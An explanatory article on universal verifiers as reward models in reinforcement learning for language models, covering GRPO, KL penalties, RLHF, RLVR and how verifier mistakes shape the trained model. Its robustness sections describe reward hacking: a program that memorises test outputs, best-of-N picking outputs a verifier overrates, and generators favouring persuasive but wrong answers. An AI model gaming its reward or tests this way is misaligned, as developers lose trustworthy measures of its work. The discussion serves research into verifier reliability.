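# Universal verifiers as reward models

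## How a language model is trained from scores

A universal verifier is a model meant to score any output on any task, so that another model can train towards higher scores. This training is a form of reinforcement learning, which is now a central part of how developers finish training large language models. The language model writes outputs, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

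A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over outputs, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, builds on that description. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole output is a product over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

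$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A program generates an answer by drawing a first token from this distribution, appending it to the prompt, and repeating until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, asking the same question four times can produce four different answers.

The simplest way to train a language model is imitation. Developers collect example outputs and adjust the model's weights to make those examples more probable, which amounts to maximising the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the examples (maximum likelihood). They do this first on enormous quantities of ordinary text and then on a smaller set of good answers to prompts. Somebody has to supply those answers, and the examples give no direct information about the model's own attempts, such as which of its usual mistakes is the worst. A scorer can grade whatever the model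 writes, including things nobody has written before.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is the generator, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. For example, the generator might answer the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" four times, with final answers of 408, 398, 418 and 408. The correct answer is 408, so a scorer that checks the final number returns 1, 0, 0 and 1.

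The average score is 0.5. Subtracting it from each score gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. These differences are the advantages, written $A_i$: how much better or worse each output did than the generator's typical attempt at this prompt. The optimiser then changes the weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make output $y_i$ more likely. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. After the step, the generator is slightly more likely to write answers like the first and fourth, and slightly less likely to write answers like the other two. A training run repeats this over many prompts. One small experiment in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu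 and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,024 outputs per round for 60 rounds.

Without subtracting the average, the raw scores 1, 0, 0, 1 would push up the two correct answers and apply no push to the wrong ones. That would also work in the long run, but the updates would be noisier. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output makes the update much less noisy and leaves its expected direction unchanged. The group average does depend a little on each output's own score, but this affects only the size of the step. If each answer's baseline were the average of the *other* three, the advantages would be ±2/3 instead of ±1/2, so all of them would grow by the same factor.

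A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse for improving reasoning. In the example the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1, −1, −1, +1. The division matters more when the scores are lopsided. With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 before dividing and about 1.73 after. So GRPO gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds. Lambert reports a 2025 proposal to drop the division because of this bias, but notes that a lone success on a very hard question may be exactly the sample worth learning from.

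If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that step. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens when prompts are too easy or too hard, or when the generator's outputs have become too alike. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a workaround in which samples with nonzero advantage are kept in a buffer and the generator is updated only once the buffer is full. A scorer therefore needs more than general accuracy. It has to distinguish between the outputs that the generator currently produces, so one that gives every essay seven out of ten is useless for training, even if seven is a fair mark.

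In methods like GRPO, every token of an output gets the same advantage, so if an answer reaches 408 through two errors that cancel, the update reinforces the errors along with the rest. The loop is also on-policy, or close to it, because the generator produces a fresh batch of outputs after every few updates. Each round of training therefore changes what the scorer has to grade.

### Two meanings of "critic"

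The baseline can also be a prediction from a second network instead of a group average. Older methods, above all Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, from 2017), train this network to predict the finished output's score from the prompt and the part of the output written so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call this network the critic and the generator the actor. *Rewarding the Unlikely* describes GRPO as omitting the critic model, but GRPO still needs something to score the outputs.

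In recent work on language models, "critic" often means a model that reads a finished output and judges it. The older kind of critic, also called a value network, predicts the scores that another component assigns, and it is trained to match those scores even if they are wrong. One training run can use both. Yin and colleagues sampled only one output per prompt, which left no group to average over, so they trained a value network to supply the baseline while a separate reward model graded the finished outputs. From here on, "critic" means the judge of finished outputs.

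### The objective and the KL penalty

Over a whole run, training of this kind tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score $r(x,y)$ over prompts $x$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and outputs $y$ written by the generator. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the generator's output distribution is from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the generator as it was before reinforcement learning began. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the generator's own outputs. An output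 that is ten times as likely under the generator as under the reference model contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the expected reward.

If the generator could represent any distribution, the best one would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$. If two answers start out equally likely and score 1 and 0, the better answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0$, nothing in the objective stops the generator from putting all its probability on whatever scores highest.

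That is fine if the score is right. The penalty exists mainly because a learned scorer is most reliable on outputs like those it was trained on, and a generator that drifts far from those can produce outputs that score well but aren't good. Developers worry less about this when a program checks the answer. Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common with the shift to checkable tasks, and that many training setups for reasoning switch them off. Yin and colleagues set $\beta = 0$ in all their runs, even those with a learned reward model, where the main reason for the penalty still applies.

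### Using a score without training

A scorer can improve results without changing the generator's weights. In best-of-N, a program draws N outputs for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, the draws are independent and the scorer never errs, then eight draws give a correct answer with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. But eight draws require eight times the generation for every prompt, for as long as the system is in use, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation during training. Best-of-N also cannot return an answer that the generator did not draw. Because only the selection changes, it is a fairly clean way to measure how much a scorer helps.

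### Scores learned from human comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down the function $r$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes capturing complex human values in a single reward function as "effectively impossible". But people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a score. Christiano and colleagues set out the approach in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

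The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers output A to output B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then fit it by maximising the sum of $\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$ over the collected pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this is nothing more exotic than logistic regression.

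The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the fit equally good. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the comparisons do not show whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. GRPO and related methods avoid the first problem because they subtract the group average, which removes any constant.

A deeper problem is the assumption that one number per output can summarise what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues use the formula but concede that this assumption is not reasonable when the data combine many raters' preferences. If three raters rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three numbers can reproduce these majority preferences, although the reward model will still return a number for each answer.

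### Scores computed by a rule

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with one computed by a program, called a rule-based verifier. For a mathematics problem with a known answer $a(x)$, the reward is 1 if the final answer in the output is equivalent to $a(x)$ and 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests, and for a formal proof, it can call a proof checker. The name dates from 2024, and the method became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering.

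RLVR needs no human comparisons, and its check does not become less reliable as the generator changes. But it works only for tasks that have a reference answer or a mechanical test, and a letter of condolence has neither. Two excellent letters may not share a sentence, so matching against an example letter fails, and no program tests for tact. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, calls writing "extremely unverifiable". RLHF can cover such tasks because it only requires people to be able to compare two outputs, but developers must pay for the comparisons, and the reward is an estimate rather than the result of a check.

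Yin and colleagues measured how much this difference in reach hurts the trained model. In each run, they trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts with the same optimiser, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use open-ended requests and measure how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a fixed rival.

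| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math prompts, rule-based verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The source of the reward made little difference on mathematics. The rule-based reward gave a slightly higher score on the hardest problems, with 14.3% against 11.7% on AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The gap on conversation was large, but most of the gain came from training on chat prompts, which a rule-based verifier cannot score. Replacing the rule with a reward model on the same mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. A language model judged both conversational benchmarks, so those scores reflect a model's preferences rather than people's.

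Developers often combine rule-based scores with reward model scores in production. Yin and colleagues also tried this, using a rule to score the mathematics half of the prompts and a reward model to score the chat half. The two kinds of score have no common unit, so the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the rule's.

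## What a universal verifier is

A universal verifier would replace the mixture of rules and reward models with a single judge. In general, a verifier computes

$$V(x, y, c) \to \text{judgement}$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the output and $c$ is anything else the verifier has to go on. This extra material might be a reference answer (a known correct answer that the generator does not see), a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted), or evidence that the verifier collects itself by searching the web or running code. It can also be empty.

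A verifier's judgement can be a verdict, a probability, a ranking or a written critique. A verdict is a pass or a fail. A probability, such as an 80% chance that the answer is correct, also shows how confident the verifier is. A ranking puts several outputs in order but doesn't show whether any of them is good. A critique explains what is wrong with an output, but training updates need numbers, so a further step has to turn the critique into a score. A verifier acts as a reward model when its judgements are used in those updates.

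A verifier can be universal in the subjects it covers, the kinds of output it judges (a number, an essay, an hour of mouse clicks) and the qualities it judges them for (truth, usefulness, humor). Not every system called a universal verifier is universal in all three ways. *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, uses the term for a system that judges only records of AI agents operating computers.

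### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of a universal verifier is one model that compares answers with references in any subject. Suppose the reference answer to a chemistry question is "2.5 mol/L" and the generator writes "0.0025 moles per millilitre". A program that matches text would mark this wrong, but a language model can recognise that the two are equal, even if it could not have solved the problem. This extends RLVR to any question with a short answer, provided someone already knows that answer.

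A stronger version is a model that can apply any rubric. For a letter of condolence, the rubric might give two points for a specific memory of the dead person and one for an offer of practical help, and subtract two for advice on how to grieve. Two very different letters can both get full marks. But whoever wrote the rubric has already done part of the judging, and a letter can meet every criterion and still sound formulaic.

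The strongest version of a universal verifier judges any output without a reference answer or a rubric. For example, given only a request for a letter of condolence and the resulting letter, it has to determine both what makes such a letter good and whether this one meets those criteria.

Each version includes the weaker ones. A reference answer works as a rubric with one criterion ("the final answer equals 408"), so a model that can apply any rubric can also compare answers with references. An unaided judge could work by writing a rubric and then applying it. The strongest version must therefore also come up with the right criteria when nobody has supplied them. Matching chemistry answers to an answer key 99% of the time does not demonstrate that ability, so accuracy figures for a "general" verifier mean little unless we know whether it was given a reference answer, a rubric, or neither.

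### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "universal verifier" reached the public in the summer of 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The model wrote its proofs in prose, without tools or internet access. In the announcement, reproduced in the forum discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei, who led the work, described olympiad solutions as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs". He wrote that progress on them "calls for going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

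Three former medallists graded each proof in the final test and gave the model 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Wei did not say in the announcement how OpenAI scored the model's attempts during training, beyond mentioning new work in "general-purpose reinforcement learning".

The term comes from press reports. The Information, a technology news outlet, published "Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5" on 1 August 2025 and "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon" three days later. Personal Learnings, a reader's annotated index of the outlet's articles, summarises the second as an account of how such verifiers could extend reinforcement learning beyond coding and mathematics to tasks that are harder to grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which draws on The Information's reporting, describes a "universal verifier" that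 automatically rates responses, "even for subjective tasks like creative writing", and reports that OpenAI used it in the olympiad model.

OpenAI's researchers described their methods more broadly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the first encouraging sign had been "progress on hard-to-verify tasks". Noam Brown, a colleague on the project, said the techniques for such tasks were general-purpose, and that OpenAI had used them in other systems or planned to. The team had avoided Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, because they wanted general reasoning methods. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Tworek also credited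 the same reinforcement learning system with OpenAI's new computer-using agent and a near-win in a programming contest.

A later interview partly confirmed the reports. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, listed "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" among the project's general-purpose advances, and said that people at OpenAI were applying them beyond mathematics. Hsu did not say whether one model did all the grading, what information the grader had, or whether it could judge a poem. Hsu also said "It's not in GPT‑5", although the press had introduced the verifier in articles about that model.

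Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, found the second-hand accounts underwhelming. Ruthenis took them to mean that OpenAI had approximated a perfect judge with a language model that had more computing power, information and tools than usual, and had then trained the generator to satisfy it. That would make the method a better-equipped version of "LLM as a judge", the technique already used to score benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Ruthenis allowed that the journalists might have misunderstood, or that OpenAI might have a clever trick that the accounts left out. If Ruthenis's reading is right, the method depends heavily on the judge's extra resources. A judge with only the same information as the generator will probably make many of the same mistakes, but one that can look up a cited paper or run code can catch errors that the generator had no way to detect.

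In *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?*, Akkus doubts that a universal verifier was the key to the olympiad result and instead credits calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right). The model's written solutions contain remarks such as "Good", and on the sixth problem it reported that it had no answer instead of inventing a proof. Akkus suggests that OpenAI rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones. Calibration might explain how the model behaved in the contest, but training it this way on proofs would still have required a verifier to decide which proofs were correct.

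### Three demands on a verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, define a verifier by three properties: it is sound, it takes few resources to run, and it is robust under optimisation. They argue that verifiers with all three exist today only in formal domains such as proof checking, program execution and games with fixed rules.

A verifier is sound if it accepts only correct outputs. A verifier that rejects everything meets this definition, but it gives every output the same score, so the generator can't learn from it. A useful verifier must also accept most correct outputs.

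Reddy M and Karmakar use "cheap" to mean that judging an output takes far fewer resources than producing it. The total resources needed for judging also matter. Even the small experiment by Yin and colleagues scored 61,440 outputs, which would take an expert about thirty years of full-time work at an hour per output.

A verifier is robust if a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. This is a stronger requirement than being right about typical outputs, because training and selection both favour whatever the verifier overrates. Reddy M and Karmakar demonstrate the difference with short programs built from operations such as "add one" and "square". A program's true score is the share of eight test cases it gets right when run. For each task, they also trained a crude verifier on 1,000 labelled programs. It scored programs without running them, using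 only their length and which operations appeared, alone and in adjacent pairs.

A program picked at random had an average true score of 0.079. When the researchers drew 2,048 programs and kept the one that did best when run, the average rose to 0.831. When they used the learned verifier to select programs instead, the true score of the selected programs peaked at around 512 draws and fell to 0.104 by 2,048, even though the verifier's scores kept rising. This happened without anyone trying to fool the verifier, because a larger pool contained more programs that it badly overrated, and best-of-N selected them. The researchers made the verifier shallow on purpose, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a capable language model as judge.

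### Which demand fails first

**A proof.** A proof written in Lean meets all three demands, although the checker does not check whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A proof in prose first fails the demand for cheap grading. Experts can judge such proofs well, and the three medallists agreed on every olympiad solution, but their time is scarce. Brown, who majored in mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that grading these proofs was beyond Brown's ability. Research-level proofs are harder still. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on ten such problems, describes correctness as "hard to establish without expert review". A language model could grade proofs cheaply, but its grading may not be sound, because one reversed inequality can invalidate pages of convincing argument.

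Commenters in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* disagreed about whether proofs are hard to verify. One pointed out that a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by computer, so success on proofs might not carry over to messier tasks. Another replied that OpenAI meant proofs are hard to verify compared with numerical answers, which a program can check trivially. Both points hold. Prose proofs take a lot of work to check, but experts who check them usually agree, which makes proofs a fairly easy case for a verifier that is supposed to be universal.

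Programs are easy to test, and when people write them in good faith, passing a thorough set of tests is good evidence of correctness. Robustness is the first property to fail. If the tests for a sorting function use ten lists, a program that stores the ten sorted lists passes but can't sort anything else. Hardly anyone would submit such a program in good faith, but if the generator happens to produce one during training, the next update reinforces it.

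A short poem takes a minute to read, but it is hard to verify soundly because it is unclear what standard the verifier should use to accept it. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground partly because people can agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than they can about poetry.

A verifier can check a business plan's arithmetic and look up the size of the market. But whether the plan is good also depends on customers, competitors and the people carrying it out, so the verifier can accept a bad plan, and soundness fails here too. Even launching the company wouldn't settle whether the plan was good, because luck and the economy also affect the outcome. The verifier could estimate each plan's probability of success, and after several years someone could check whether about 30% of the plans it rated at 30% had succeeded. But a training step compares several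 plans written for the same prompt, and accurate probabilities across hundreds of different companies are weak evidence that the verifier can rank four versions of one plan.

A randomised trial is a sound test of a novel diet, at least for outcomes such as weight or blood pressure. But each trial needs many participants and takes months or years, while a generator can propose a thousand diets in an afternoon. A verifier could quickly check each diet for calories, vitamins and known dangers, and predict its other effects from trials of similar diets. Those trials are less informative about more novel diets.

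Reddy M and Karmakar propose training a model to predict real outcomes, using its predictions as the immediate reward, and correcting it as results come in. This is meant to address the objection that feedback from the real world is too sparse and slow for training. In their experiments, the real outcome is what happens when a program runs, which is available almost at once. They have not shown that the approach works when each correction takes years to arrive.

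### What no procedure can decide, and what judges dispute

No verifier can judge every possible output correctly, however much computing power it has. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 extends this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting every list correctly.

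This limit is less severe in practice. The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove many particular programs correct. A verifier can also abstain, or developers can require the generator to submit a formal proof with its program and have a checker verify the proof mechanically. The drawback of requiring proofs is that the verifier rejects correct programs that the generator cannot prove correct. Reddy M and Karmakar describe a similar drawback, the "legibility tax", in which requiring checkable formats may exclude valid ideas that are hard to formalise.

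Disagreement between competent judges is a different problem, and neither more computing power nor a formal proof removes it. If half of a poem's experienced readers find it moving and the other half find it sentimental, there may be no single correct verdict. Developers can train the verifier to predict the taste of a particular group, to estimate what share of readers would like the poem, or to check narrower qualities on which readers agree, such as whether the lines scan. Each option replaces "Is this poem good?" with a question that has an answer. If the chosen question favours one group's taste, a generator trained on the scores will learn to write for that group.

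## Why a verifier used for training is a reward model

Whatever question a verifier answers, reinforcement learning uses the answer only as a number. A short argument leads from this fact to the conclusion that a universal verifier, once somebody trains a generator against it, is a reward model:

1. The update to the generator depends on the judge only through the numbers it returns.
2. A universal verifier returns a number for any task and any output.
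3. Inside the training loop, it is therefore a reward function. If developers built it by training a model on data, it is a reward model.

A reward function is anything that assigns a number to a task and an output, and a reward model is a learned reward function. The Lean proof checker is a reward function but not a reward model, because it isn't learned. *Rewarding the Unlikely*, which trains a generator to write Lean proofs, uses the same symbol for the verifier and the reward function. If universal verifiers used for training are reward models, then what researchers know about reward models, including how they fail, applies to them too.

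Researchers already use the two terms almost interchangeably. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, say reward models are "also known as verifiers". *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, keeps the RLHF objective but "replaces the reward model with a verification function". Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade prose proofs and then trained a proof generator "using the verifier as the reward model". Shared vocabulary doesn't prove the argument, though, and both of its premises need some qualification.

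### Only numbers enter the update

The judge affects the basic update, $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, only through the advantage $A_i$, since the gradient term involves only the generator. In the 17 × 24 example, the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 would change the weights in the same way whether they came from a string comparison, a language model or a maths teacher.

A verifier can serve as a reward model because reinforcement learning needs only the verifier's score. A small change in the generator's weights slightly shifts the probability of each word but doesn't change the words already drawn, so the optimiser cannot compute a gradient from the score back through the text to the weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning to train on such scores.

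Developers can swap one verifier for another. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes rewards in four ways, depending on the dataset: an exact string match, a program that checks for equivalent mathematical expressions, a set of tests for code, and a language model that reads the reference answer and replies YES or NO.

Many judges use more than the task and the output. A reference answer causes no difficulty, because it is fixed for each prompt and can count as part of the function: $r(x,y) = V(x, y, c(x))$. A verifier that searches the web may score the same output differently next month. A language model that samples its assessment at random may give an essay 6 on one reading and 8 on the next. In the basic update, the expected change in the weights depends only on the essay's average score, so that average is the reward function and the scatter adds noise.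 (With GRPO this is only approximately true, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores.)

Judges that compare outputs are a harder case, because an output's score depends on what else the generator wrote. Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* describes experiments with a judge that scores outputs singly, in pairs or in threes. If an output's score is the share of comparisons it wins against the generator's other outputs, the average score stays at one half throughout training, however much the outputs improve. Each update still uses only numerical scores, but no fixed function $r(x,y)$ produces them.

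### Turning judgements into numbers

The second premise is easy to satisfy because it requires only a number for any output, and the number doesn't have to be accurate. Even a random number generator would satisfy it. But if a verifier returns a verdict or a critique, somebody has to choose how to convert it into a score.

Even a pass-or-fail verdict can be converted into a reward in different ways. For some of their runs, Yin and colleagues used a small language model to compare final answers with references. It gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it could not find a final answer. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer conversion, in which the reward is the probability that a language model assigns to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Shao and colleagues' verifier writes an analysis of a proof and then gives 1 if the proof is complete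 and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

There is no obvious way to convert an abstention into a reward. If developers count "I can't tell" as 0, the generator learns to avoid outputs that the verifier can't assess, including correct ones. If they drop those outputs from the batch, the generator learns nothing from them. Strictly speaking, the reward function is the verifier together with the rule developers chose for converting its verdicts into rewards.

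### What a verifier's error does to the generator

With a KL penalty and a fixed reward function, training aims for the distribution introduced earlier with the penalty, written here with the factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

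In words, each output's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Take one prompt and any candidate distribution $q$ over its outputs. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$ and merging the logarithms gives

$$\sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

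The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $q$. The divergence on the right is never negative and equals zero only when $q = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal distribution. The proof does not depend on where $r$ came from. The formula for $\pi^*$ is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory and earlier reinforcement learning, before language model researchers "largely rediscovered" it.

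Suppose a generator gives one of three answers to a question: a plainly wrong one with probability 0.6, the right one with probability 0.3, and a persuasive but wrong one with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a score of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2$, about 7.4, and a score of 0 leaves it unchanged. An accurate verifier scores the answers 0, 1 and 0. Their weights become 0.6, 2.22 and 0.1, and dividing by the total of 2.92 gives the new probabilities. A second verifier gives the same scores, except that it mistakenly gives the persuasive answer a score of 1.

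| Answer | Starting probability | After training, accurate verifier | After training, mistaken verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly wrong | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The mistake doubles the persuasive answer's share, whereas the accurate verifier would have cut it by two thirds. The right answer's share also doubles, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would think the training run had succeeded.

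Even with the accurate verifier, the generator is wrong 24% of the time because of the KL penalty. At the optimum, the expected score is 0.76 and the divergence is 0.45, so the objective is $0.76 - 0.5 \times 0.45$, or about 0.54. Always giving the right answer would raise the expected score to 1 but increase the divergence to 1.20, lowering the objective to 0.40.

Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty but does not correct the verifier's mistake. At $\beta = 0.1$, the plainly wrong answer has almost no probability, while the right answer has 0.75 and the persuasive one 0.25. Their ratio is still three to one, as it was before training, because equal scores multiply both weights by the same factor. If the verifier scored the persuasive answer slightly higher than the right one, at 1.1, the persuasive answer's probability would be 0.24 at $\beta = 0.5$, 0.48 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.98 at $\beta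 = 0.02$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that even as the penalty vanishes, the optimum remains among the outputs that the starting model can produce.

Actual training only approximates this optimum. A run ends after a limited number of updates. The generator also uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns from one question changes its answers to others. If a verifier rewards a persuasive style on one prompt, the generator may adopt that style on prompts where the verifier would have caught an error.

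### Adding a constant changes nothing

Suppose the accurate verifier scored the three answers 5, 6 and 5 instead of 0, 1 and 0. Every weight and their total would be $e^{10}$ times larger, so the probabilities would stay at 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions have the same optimal generator if their difference depends only on the prompt. Adding a constant also leaves the expected update unchanged, because a constant reward pushes up every output in proportion to how often it appears, and these pushes cancel.

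Training uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a strict verifier and a lenient one can be equally good for training. Suppose one verifier scores correct proofs 0.9 and incorrect proofs 0.8, and another scores them 0.1 and 0. They train the generator identically. But someone checking whether a particular proof is valid needs the level of the score. A journal that accepted every proof scoring above 0.5 would accept everything if it used the first verifier and nothing if it used the second.

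The size of those differences does matter. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The downward shift has no effect, but doubling the gap between right and wrong answers is equivalent to halving $\beta$. In the three-answer example, the right answer's share would rise from 0.76 to 0.96. Multiplying the scores and $\beta$ by the same factor leaves the optimum unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out.

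Differences in score range are a practical problem for a verifier that covers many tasks. If its scores range from 0 to 10 on essays and from 0 to 1 on mathematics, a single value of $\beta$ restrains the generator only one-tenth as strongly on essays. Its developers can ignore differences in average strictness between the two subjects, but they have to keep the spread of scores comparable.

### What the equivalence leaves out

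Two reward functions used the same way in training can produce different generators. Yin and colleagues also trained on questions from many subjects, mostly scientific. When they used a preference reward model instead of a language model that compared final answers, every mathematics score changed by no more than 1.5 points, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.1% to 47.8%. The reward model scored the whole response, not just the final answer.

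A preference reward model learns from people's choices between outputs, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula, while a correctness verifier learns from labels of right and wrong. The difference is clearest when all the generator's attempts are wrong. A perfect correctness verifier scores them all 0, so the generator learns nothing from them. A preference reward model still ranks them and pushes the generator towards the wrong answer people would like best, which helps if that answer is nearly right but does harm if it is merely persuasive.

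However, the labels do not fully determine what a learned judge measures. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on school mathematics problems using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the individual steps than with the labels it had learned from. The researchers then trained one generator directly on the final-answer check and another on this reward model. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4% of the first generator's contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% of the second's. In this experiment, the reward model was a better reward than the exact check it had learned from, although the researchers caution that its preference for sound steps may be specific to the dataset.

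Scores from a well-calibrated correctness verifier are comparable across prompts, so 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right whether the problem is in algebra or chemistry. Preference data don't provide such a common scale. This doesn't affect the optimum for a single prompt, but developers need comparable scores to find out which problems the generator has solved, or to keep only its best outputs from a mixed collection.

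A judge can score an answer immediately, or it can first reason, use tools, or consult a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls judges with reference answers "reference-based reward systems". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* shows its judge the reference answer but withholds the generator's reasoning to avoid biasing the judge. Facebook Research argues that generators can more easily exploit reward models that give a score without reasoning. These choices affect which mistakes a judge makes, and the optimal-generator formula applies to mistaken scores as it does to any others.

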